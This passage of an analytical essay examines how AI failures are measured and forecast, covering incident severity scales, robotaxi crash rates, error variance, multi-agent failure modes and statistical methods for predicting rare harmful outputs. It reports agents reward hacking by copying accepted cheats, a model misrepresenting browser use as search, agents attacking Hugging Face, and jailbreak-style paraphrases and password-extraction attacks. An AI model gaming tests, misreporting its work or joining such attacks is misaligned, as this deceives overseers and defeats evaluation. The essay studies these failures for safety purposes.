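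These results don't measure harm. An invented court case does a great deal of damage if a lawyer relies on it, but none if the reader is idly curious. Converting the slope into a tail exponent would require knowing how much harm each point on the scale represents. If each additional point meant ten times as much harm, the exponent would equal b, and if it meant a hundred times as much, half of b. Wang also accepts that a scale ending at 4 can't establish a heavy tail in the usual sense. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of the 21 models.

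### Ratings from one to five

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harm using the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which lists 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". These ratings order incidents by severity, but they don't show how many times larger one loss is than another, which is what a tail exponent depends on. Level 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as level 2. The lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind.

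A scale with fixed boundaries is more useful for estimating the exponent. In a related scale that MIT FutureTech used to survey experts, level 3 covers financial losses from $1 million to $100 million and level 4 covers losses from $100 million to $10 billion. If every incident were assigned to the right level, an analyst could roughly estimate the exponent by comparing the number of losses above $1 million with the number above $100 million.

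Small rating errors would badly distort that calculation. Suppose there are 900 incidents at level 3 and nine at level 4, which implies an exponent of about 1. If the language model that assigns the ratings puts just 2% of the level 3 incidents one level too high, level 4 grows from nine to 27 and the exponent drops to about 0.76. The real error rate is probably higher. In 2025 the AI Incident Database reported that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two levels in about 20% of spot-checked incidents. Some categories are also nearly empty. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* rates only one incident above negligible for direct environmental damage.

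Wide levels also hide important differences between incidents. On the survey scale, level 3 for physical harm covers 1 to 99 deaths and level 4 covers 100 to a million, so one level 4 incident could kill ten thousand times as many people as another. The nuclear industry's official scale has the same defect. It stops at 7, but Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated that Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

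### Robotaxis

Robotaxi records include a known amount of exposure, which most AI incident data lack. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers therefore read 736 reports from all robotaxi companies and kept the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

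Sixty-four of these crashes involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower than for human drivers, partly because about half of the Waymo cars were empty. Two of the 64 crashes caused serious injuries and none caused a death.

This is strong evidence about ordinary crashes, but 50 million miles is too few to compare deaths. At the human rate in the study, about 1.1 fatal crashes would have happened over that distance. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is about 2.7 times the human rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer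 than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Driverless cars would need to travel about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their fatal crash rate is below the human one. Waymo reports 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, so researchers may soon be able to make the comparison. They will have to account for the higher reporting threshold that regulators set in June 2025. Future data will contain fewer minor crashes, so the average recorded crash will look more severe even if the crashes themselves have not changed.

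More miles of driving data would not necessarily show how likely the most severe incidents are. A single crash can hurt only the people in and around a few vehicles. A much larger loss would probably need a common cause, such as a faulty update to a whole fleet at once, and a record of separate crashes is a poor guide to how often that might happen.

### An inference by analogy

The claim that AI harm has a heavy tail is therefore inferred by analogy, since none of these sources yields a tail exponent for it. ERRORQUAKE has many observations but does not measure harm, the MIT tracker rates harm without measuring its size, and the robotaxi study has too few severe crashes to estimate an exponent.

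The analogy with other industries is still reasonable, especially for data breaches. AI products also range from a few users to hundreds of millions, and one fault can reach all of them. But researchers tend to study tails in fields already known for disasters, so the measured exponents may not be typical. Treating an exponent of 0.55 or 0.7 from another industry as a property of AI would be a mistake, particularly in forecasts.

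If the exponent's true value is near 1, about 100 incidents with known losses above a consistently reported threshold would be enough to estimate it directly to within about 0.2. The main obstacle is that incident databases seldom record the loss.

Even a well-measured heavy tail would not show that small triggers cause severe incidents. Maillart and Sornette, for example, explain the heavy tail in their data largely by the size of the victims. Most organisations are small and a few are enormous, and the largest possible theft grows somewhat faster than the organisation's size. Together these facts give an exponent of about 0.77, close to the one they measured. They infer that once thieves are inside an organisation, taking many records is hardly more difficult than taking a few.

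This explanation is uncertain, because Edwards and colleagues found no significant link between the size of a university and the size of its breaches. But a heavy tail could arise this way without any marginal condition. If thieves used the same method against every company and always copied every record, the number of records stolen would vary as much as the number each company held. Likewise, if AI products with very different numbers of users had the same fault, the harm would vary with the number of users. To find out whether a small condition made the difference, researchers have to hold the scale constant and change the condition.

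## Experiments on how small changes in conditions alter AI behaviour

An experimenter can run an AI system hundreds of times, changing one condition and keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with the Tempe crash. But a model may answer the same question differently on two tries, so researchers first have to measure how much its behaviour varies when they change nothing.

### Errors that differ from one try to the next

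Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by putting each question to a model at least 30 times. They split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same error, but its answers average 10, so all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

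The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitudes, for example to being disconnected. The researchers recorded which of a project's tests each repair passed. They also varied the worked examples that came before each science or general-knowledge question, so the variance on those questions includes the effect of a small change in conditions as well as chance.

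In every setting, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer half of the answers than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, because the experimenters did not set the length. When they did raise the amount of reasoning allowed, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning is therefore more likely to be a sign that a model is having difficulty than the cause of its errors.

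The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed as erratic or became more so on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias (systematic error) shrank faster than their variance (inconsistent error).

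From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and will be less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In a blog post about the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which would produce consistent errors.

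### Does a varying answer mean aimless behaviour?

The main published criticism is that the experiments measured something narrower than the prediction requires. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks but objects to calling this incoherence. The method needs a known right answer, as on a test, which much real work lacks. Kinne adds that the method overlooks a third kind of failure, in which a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its answers drift from the truth.

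The first point is right, and Hägele and colleagues list the need for well-defined targets as a limitation. The second is weaker. Steady drift in one direction would count as bias if anyone had the right answers to compare it with, so the obstacle is again the lack of right answers. As evidence, Kinne cites a study of AI medical devices in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. These recalls could equally well result from faults the devices had from the start. Kinne also founded a company that offers a method for detecting this kind of drift.

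More basically, the formula classes almost any rare failure as incoherent, whatever its cause. If a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs, its average squared error is p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore 1 − p. A model that deliberately sabotaged one run in 20 would score 95%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, so this measure would class the attack mostly as variance, even though they worked together.

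This arithmetic does not account for the finding about long reasoning. On harder tasks p is higher, which would lower the score, but Hägele and colleagues found higher scores. The arithmetic does mean, however, that a high score is poor evidence that a model has no goal.

Other readers had raised similar objections before Kinne, and Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post in response. The post now says that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur, and that the measure's relationship with a model's intelligence is inconsistent. They still present the results as "a piece of evidence" for the industrial-accident prediction, which is fair if they mean a small piece.

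The comparison with industrial accidents also leaves out most of what causes them. At Three Mile Island and Tempe, a lapse or a chance event triggered the accident, but existing conditions determined how much harm followed. A distracted AI could cause a reactor meltdown only if the plant had no safeguard that worked independently of the AI. A failure can also be foreseeable even when the outcome of a single run is unpredictable, because an assessor can repeat the task and estimate how often it goes wrong.

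### Easy questions, asked again and again

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form families of four, within which the wording, the objects or the layout changes slightly (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers also repeated the prompts.

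The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and across all the variants in a family. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough.

Some of that fall occurs simply because all the answers in a family must be right. Four tries at each of four prompts make 16 answers, and a model that erred at random 3% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families, which means that these models' failures depend partly on the particular question as well as on chance.

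Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Some visual weaknesses appear in every run. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of how well models see, reports that eight models all failed 461 of its 2,876 items in each of three runs. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. An assessor would find a weakness like that quickly. The failures that Kelly and colleagues measured take more tries to find, but the assessor would still know to start with pictures.

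Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and they chose questions where a failure would look absurd. The 85.8% therefore doesn't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. It also combines repetition with rewording, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a small change in the question.

### How agents learn to cheat from a teammate

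*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) isolated the effects of small changes in conditions in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. Each agent had to write code for a problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or they could cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

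When Vaid had agents work alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The teammate's example explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, with no teammate's work to copy, 30 out of 68 cheated (44%). In a later experiment, 44% of agents cheated when they saw no accepted cheat, and 96% did when they saw one. A true and apparently harmless sentence may therefore account for a large part of the effect. The sentence would probably do no damage if the tests were correct, because an agent that wanted to pass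 would write correct code. The damage required both the sentence and a faulty test, which makes this a small, controlled example of a harmful coincidence.

Vaid also tested other single changes, with these results for the model used in most of the experiments, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Change | Share that cheated before | Share that cheated after |
|---|---|---|
| The record adds that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
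| An agent wrote the sample cheat, instead of the experimenter | 13% | 57% |
| An honest agent posts a warning in the team chat | 76% | 15% |
| A second honest agent posts a warning too | 15% | 3% |
| An honest agent leaves a note in the shared record instead | 96% | 93% |

The timing of a warning also mattered. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

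Vaid favours the explanation that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission. That fits the effect of changing only the label, but it can't explain why so many agents copied a cheat that the system had rejected. The record also showed them a way to pass a test that correct code could not pass. Both explanations are probably right, and they call for different remedies. A company could remove the permission by checking work against hidden tests before accepting it, but to remove the method it would have to keep rejected cheats out of the record.

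Vaid then tested how far cheating would spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid programmed one agent in each network to cheat in every round, while another 64 always submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of the remaining 191 agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The planted cheater did not start most of this cheating. The initial 11% was about 21 agents, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 must have cheated without seeing a neighbour do so. Vaid found a likely reason in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

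The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always copied the cheat. A company that tested only one of them would get a misleading picture of how readily cheating spreads. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may also depend on the task.

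These are the best experiments so far on how a marginal condition changes what AI agents do. However, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and none of the cheating did harm. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Sorting the failures of agent teams

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures of every kind in groups of agents. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories: flaws in the system's design, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. For example, an agent may ignore its instructions, fail to ask about an ambiguous request, or stop before the task is finished. Human experts defined the modes, but a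 language model applied most of the labels.

A failure mode describes how a run went wrong but doesn't necessarily identify the condition that caused it. Cemri and colleagues began to look for such conditions by redesigning systems and rerunning them, which raised success rates by 9.4 percentage points in one case and 15.6 in another. These gains suggest that the arrangement of the agents contributed to the failures, though many remain unexplained.

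*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 modes to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones, which can't be done with incident databases. Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, best separated the two groups. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Because half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs had the same fault, finding it in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. The comparison is also partly circular, because a failed run is likely to contain more wrong results for an agent to approve.

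Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built simulated workplaces in which they could vary one organisational condition, such as a deadline or an incentive, while holding the underlying risk fixed. In one of them, several customer-service agents can each pay compensation up to an individual limit, and the company caps the total for each customer. If three agents may each pay $50 and the cap is $100, all three can stay within their limits and together exceed the cap. Ma and colleagues name 13 risks of this kind and found that such failures recurred across the types of risk they tested.

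*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that the 14 modes leave out failures that occur when several agents read and change the same data at once. It searched 600 of the traces for one such failure and found none, so the problem would have been hard to discover from this collection. The labels are also unreliable. *MASIF* (2026) used a language model to look for hidden failures in 1,828 traces, most from the same collection. When people checked 45 of the traces, they found 21 failures that the model had missed. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about why a run failed even when given the same information.

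### Could testers list the conditions beforehand?

A few ordinary conditions had the largest effects in these experiments. They include a task that an agent can't complete honestly, instructions that explain how the system grades work, and the ability to see what other agents have done. They also include the choice of model and the instructions and software around it. In OpenAI's tests, differences in those instructions and software changed the rate of attacks by a factor of up to 100.

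A list of that length is practical to test. Eight conditions, each present or absent, have 256 combinations. Vaid used 84 agents in most conditions. Testing every combination with that many agents would take 21,504, only slightly more than Vaid ran.

Testers may be able to predict some failures from a system's design. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. When agents worked in sequence, later ones became confident without checking whether earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. When agents criticised one another, a correct minority view could disappear. The study concludes that predicting a system's likely failure modes from its specification alone "appears feasible". This result is encouraging but preliminary, because the study matched only three cases to the 14 failure modes,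 and one case did not fit any single mode well.

All this suggests that assessors can foresee at least broad classes of such failures. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* had already warned in August 2025 that interactions between agents could create new failures and, through feedback, make known ones more common. The warning was too general for a company to work out which sentence to remove from a prompt, but it was a good reason to test agents in groups.

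The claim is better supported for the details. Researchers can only test conditions they have thought of, so a short list of tested conditions doesn't prove that the full list is short. Two of Vaid's results show how easily a sensible test could have missed the problem. Agents copied a cheat written by another agent more than four times as often as one written by the experimenter, and few testers would think to vary that. In the networks, cheating spread on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second, so a tester who happened to choose the second problem would have found nothing wrong.

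Testing every combination on a short list would also reveal only fairly common failures. A combination that never fails in 84 runs could still fail about 3.5% of the time, or about 3,500 times in 100,000 uses.

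## Forecasting rare model behaviour from tests

The figure of 3.5% after 84 clean runs comes from a general rule about tests in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean tests, a system could still fail in 3 uses out of 10,000, or 30,000 times in 100 million uses. To show that 100 million uses would bring no more than one failure on average, a company would need 300 million clean tests. In AISI's tests of July 2026, the 44 clean runs of five models are consistent with a combined failure rate of almost 7%.

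The rule treats each test as a pass or a fail, which discards information. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one test might refuse it every time, or 999 times in 1,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an e-mail that tricks people into revealing their bank details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

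### From the worst tested query to the worst in use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that never occurred in their tests. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few queries where it is highest.

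To forecast how high the highest will be among many more queries, they use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three known distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that theirs follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

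ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line,

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. In a deployment of n queries, the worst should be about a one-in-n query, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Converting that score back gives the forecast probability.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 2 in a billion, and one in 1,000 has at least 4.5 in 100,000. −ln p then halves from 20 to 10. If the straight-line trend continues, it halves again with every tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.7%, and the worst in 100,000 about 8%. A tester who ran each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure.

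The same line also gives the chance of at least one bad answer across all queries, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results on a much larger set. They also had a model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant, and measured how likely each was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as resisting a shutdown. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from powers of ten. The last column shows the errors of a simpler method that fits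 a log-normal curve to all the test queries.

| Quantity forecast | Size of the larger set | Average miss | Average miss, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one specific harmful answer | 10,000 to 90,000 | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries likely to draw out a key word | Up to 100,000 | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Highest probability of an answer containing the key word, from repeated sampling | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.5-fold | Not available |
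| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |

The errors behind the 47-fold average vary widely. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Even those misses seldom mattered much, because most of the probabilities were tiny and the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. The factors in the last two rows are small partly because a forecast can't be off by a large factor when the true value is near 1 and the test has already come close to it.

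Developers most need a warning when no test query has an elicitation probability above 50% but a later query does. With repeated sampling, the method predicted this in 75% of such cases and missed the other 25%.

The longest of these extrapolations covered roughly a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, because that requires only a somewhat longer line on a logarithmic graph. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion would make the line about twice as long as any they checked, and they had no data on whether it stays straight that far.

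### Estimating very small probabilities

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because drawing thousands of answers to every query takes too much compute. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this measure underestimates the probability that the model reveals it. Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of any harmful answer, using *importance sampling*.

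They first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They draw k answers from the unsafe version, and another model judges which are harmful. Each harmful answer then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version half the time. Out of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 are harmful. Each of these counts for about 1/5,000, so the average over all 500 answers is about 1 in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate. If the 500 answers came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were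 harmful.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check the smallest estimates, such as the probability of 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues gave for one query. The estimate can also be too low if the unsafe version misbehaves differently from the original, because a small sample may then miss the harmful answers that the original is most likely to give.

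The method needs access to the model's weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without building an unsafe version. It keeps shifting effort towards half-finished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event.

Because the estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could also measure how much a small change of wording matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for "the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes", but a 28% chance when asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". This is an extreme example of a marginal condition, since the second wording was the worst of the 25 paraphrases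 and most rewordings mattered less. A tester who used only the original wording would have judged the request safe.

Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst of n new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose probability of a harmful answer is at most τ, and the new queries are independent,

P(at least one of n exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of queries exceed the threshold τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will. The formula was tested on 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests, with F estimated from a random 30% and used to make predictions for the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds.

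This was an easy test. The second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas Jones and colleagues tried to extrapolate a hundredfold or more. Each request had 25 paraphrases and the split was random, so every request almost certainly appeared in both sets, and the forecast covered new wordings of requests already in the first set.

The formula also cannot predict a query worse than any in the test, because Angell and colleagues took F directly from the test results without fitting a curve to the tail. If none of the roughly 2,300 test queries exceeds τ, the formula gives a zero chance that any of the 5,400 others will. By the rule of three, a clean result on 2,300 queries is consistent with a rate of about 1 in 770. At that rate, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of the 5,400 would exceed τ.

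### When the tests lack a condition

Jones and colleagues, like Angell and colleagues in their formula, assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A small example shows how much the forecasts depend on this assumption.

Suppose an assistant works normally unless a customer attaches a file in an old format, which happens in one query out of 100,000. It then gives a dangerous answer half the time. The company tests a random sample of 10,000 real queries, which has a 90% chance of containing no old files. Suppose it contains none. The ten highest scores lie exactly on a straight line, and the company extrapolates from them to forecast that the worst of the next 10 million queries will have a 1% chance of a dangerous answer. In fact, about 100 of those queries will include an old file, and about 50 will receive a dangerous answer. The test results would have been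 the same if the assistant had handled old files perfectly, so no analysis of them could have revealed the problem.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the general formula. If a rare kind of query makes up a share ε of the m test queries' source and a share ε′ of the N queries in use, the chance that the tests miss it and the deployment meets it is

(1 − ε)ᵐ × [1 − (1 − ε′)ᴺ].

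In the example, this chance is 90%, and a test of 300,000 queries would reduce it to 5%. But if the condition does not yet exist during testing, ε is zero, and the chance stays close to 100% however many tests the company runs. Knight Capital was in that position. The exchange's new programme had not opened in July 2012, so no order that month carried the flag that switched on Power Peg, and even an enormous sample of those orders would have passed.

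Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that fitting the tail with more points or a more flexible curve doesn't reduce this error. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity even when their worst cases are arbitrarily far apart. A company therefore can't rely on checking that its tests resemble real use overall.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested Jones and colleagues' forecast on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Using prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They split the prompts at random into test and deployment sets, so a change in how people use the models can't explain the error. Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only 34% of their main forecasts,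 so the direction of the error evidently depends on the prompts and the behaviour. An offensive first word is a crude measure of harm, but eleven underestimates out of eleven are a good reason not to treat the forecast as a safe upper limit.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and the attacks most likely to extract it were too rare to appear in most test sets. Training cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and also made leaks far less likely. But the training data included attacks of the same rare kind, so the method works for a condition that somebody has already identified.

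### Drawing tests from real use

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study changes in the kinds of queries a model receives. They hope that future queries will usually resemble past ones, in which case a developer can draw tests from earlier use or a small trial release. They admit that a trial can't capture later changes, and that attackers may adapt to the model.

OpenAI has since tested much of this idea. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and, after release, compared the counts with those from real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases.

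The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) were typically good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

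To find the cause of the large errors, the researchers repeated the simulation with conversations from GPT-5.4's own release, which removed any difference in the queries. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For fairly common behaviour, queries from one release therefore represent those from the next quite well. The simulated set-up caused more of the error, much as the software around OpenAI's models had changed the rate of attacks in its hacking tests.

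Even so, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It did better mainly where behaviour changed, coming closer to the true rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from older conversations were less accurate but still useful. Those based on WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, had an average error of 2.4-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent data.

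Tests drawn from real use are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but almost all of those from traditional evaluations. Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI used one model to imitate the agents' tools. Once that model had the original files and records, a second model could no longer tell the imitated tools from the real ones.

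OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A product that handles 100 million messages a day could have almost 500 daily failures of one kind and remain below that limit. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they accept that this would also fail if a new feature creates risks that old conversations can't bring out.

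Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer can track the highest elicitation probability so far and refit the line as new queries arrive. This should work when use changes gradually, because queries of a new kind will raise the highest probabilities before many of them have caused harm. It offers little protection if the first query of a new kind can do severe damage.

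The formulas also assume that queries are independent, which can fail when agents are connected. In OpenAI's July incident, one agent's message board drew in hundreds of other agents, so a forecast of how often a single agent would misbehave could not have predicted the size of the attack.

### A bad output and its consequences

All these methods forecast how often a model produces a bad output, but the harm also depends on what happens next. Suppose two products each produce one bad output in a million uses and have 100 million uses a day. An accurate forecast for either would be 100 bad outputs a day. If the first is a chatbot and one bad answer in 10,000 leads someone to do harm, it causes harm about once in 100 days. If the second is an agent and one bad command in ten reaches live data, it causes harm ten times a day.

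In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come closer to combining frequency with severity. They measure how extreme a response is, for example by its length, and estimate in stages the chance that it exceeds a given level. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, one in ten prompts similar to those reaches the second, and one in ten similar to those reaches the third, the chance of reaching the third level is 1 in 1,000. They generate the prompts artificially and caution that the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. The results also changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently.

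The length of a response is a reasonable measure of severity when the harm is a large computing bill, because the bill grows with length. For most other harms, the output alone is a poor guide to severity. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added a delay before deletion. The delay greatly reduced the likely loss from a mistaken command, but it would not have changed a forecast of how often agents issue one.

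## Forecasting severe incidents from past ones

Tests can show how often a model issues a bad command, but not how much damage the command will do. For that, forecasters look at the damage AI systems have already done. They usually start with a base rate:

expected incidents = (past incidents / past exposure) × future exposure.

Suppose agents caused 20 losses of more than $1 million last year while carrying out 10 million tasks. If companies give them 30 million tasks next year, the forecast is 60 losses. For AI, every input to this calculation is doubtful.

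The count of past incidents includes only those that somebody noticed and reported, and it depends on how "incident" is defined. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of Uber's test cars running red lights, which is an incident in the database but would be a near miss under the OECD's definition. A forecaster who takes the count from the database, and the share of severe cases from a source that includes only actual harm, will predict too many severe incidents.

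Companies seldom publish how much their AI systems are used, and without that data a forecaster can't tell whether a rise in incidents comes from more use or from more dangerous systems.

The forecaster must also choose a comparison class, the group of systems whose past incidents are used to predict future ones. Developers replace their models within months, so a narrow class contains few incidents. If the current model has had three, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8. Pooling five generations of models gives a more stable estimate, but it may be wrong if the incident rate is changing. If equal use of successive generations produced 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 incidents, the average is 6.2, but continuing the trend gives 0.5 for the next generation.

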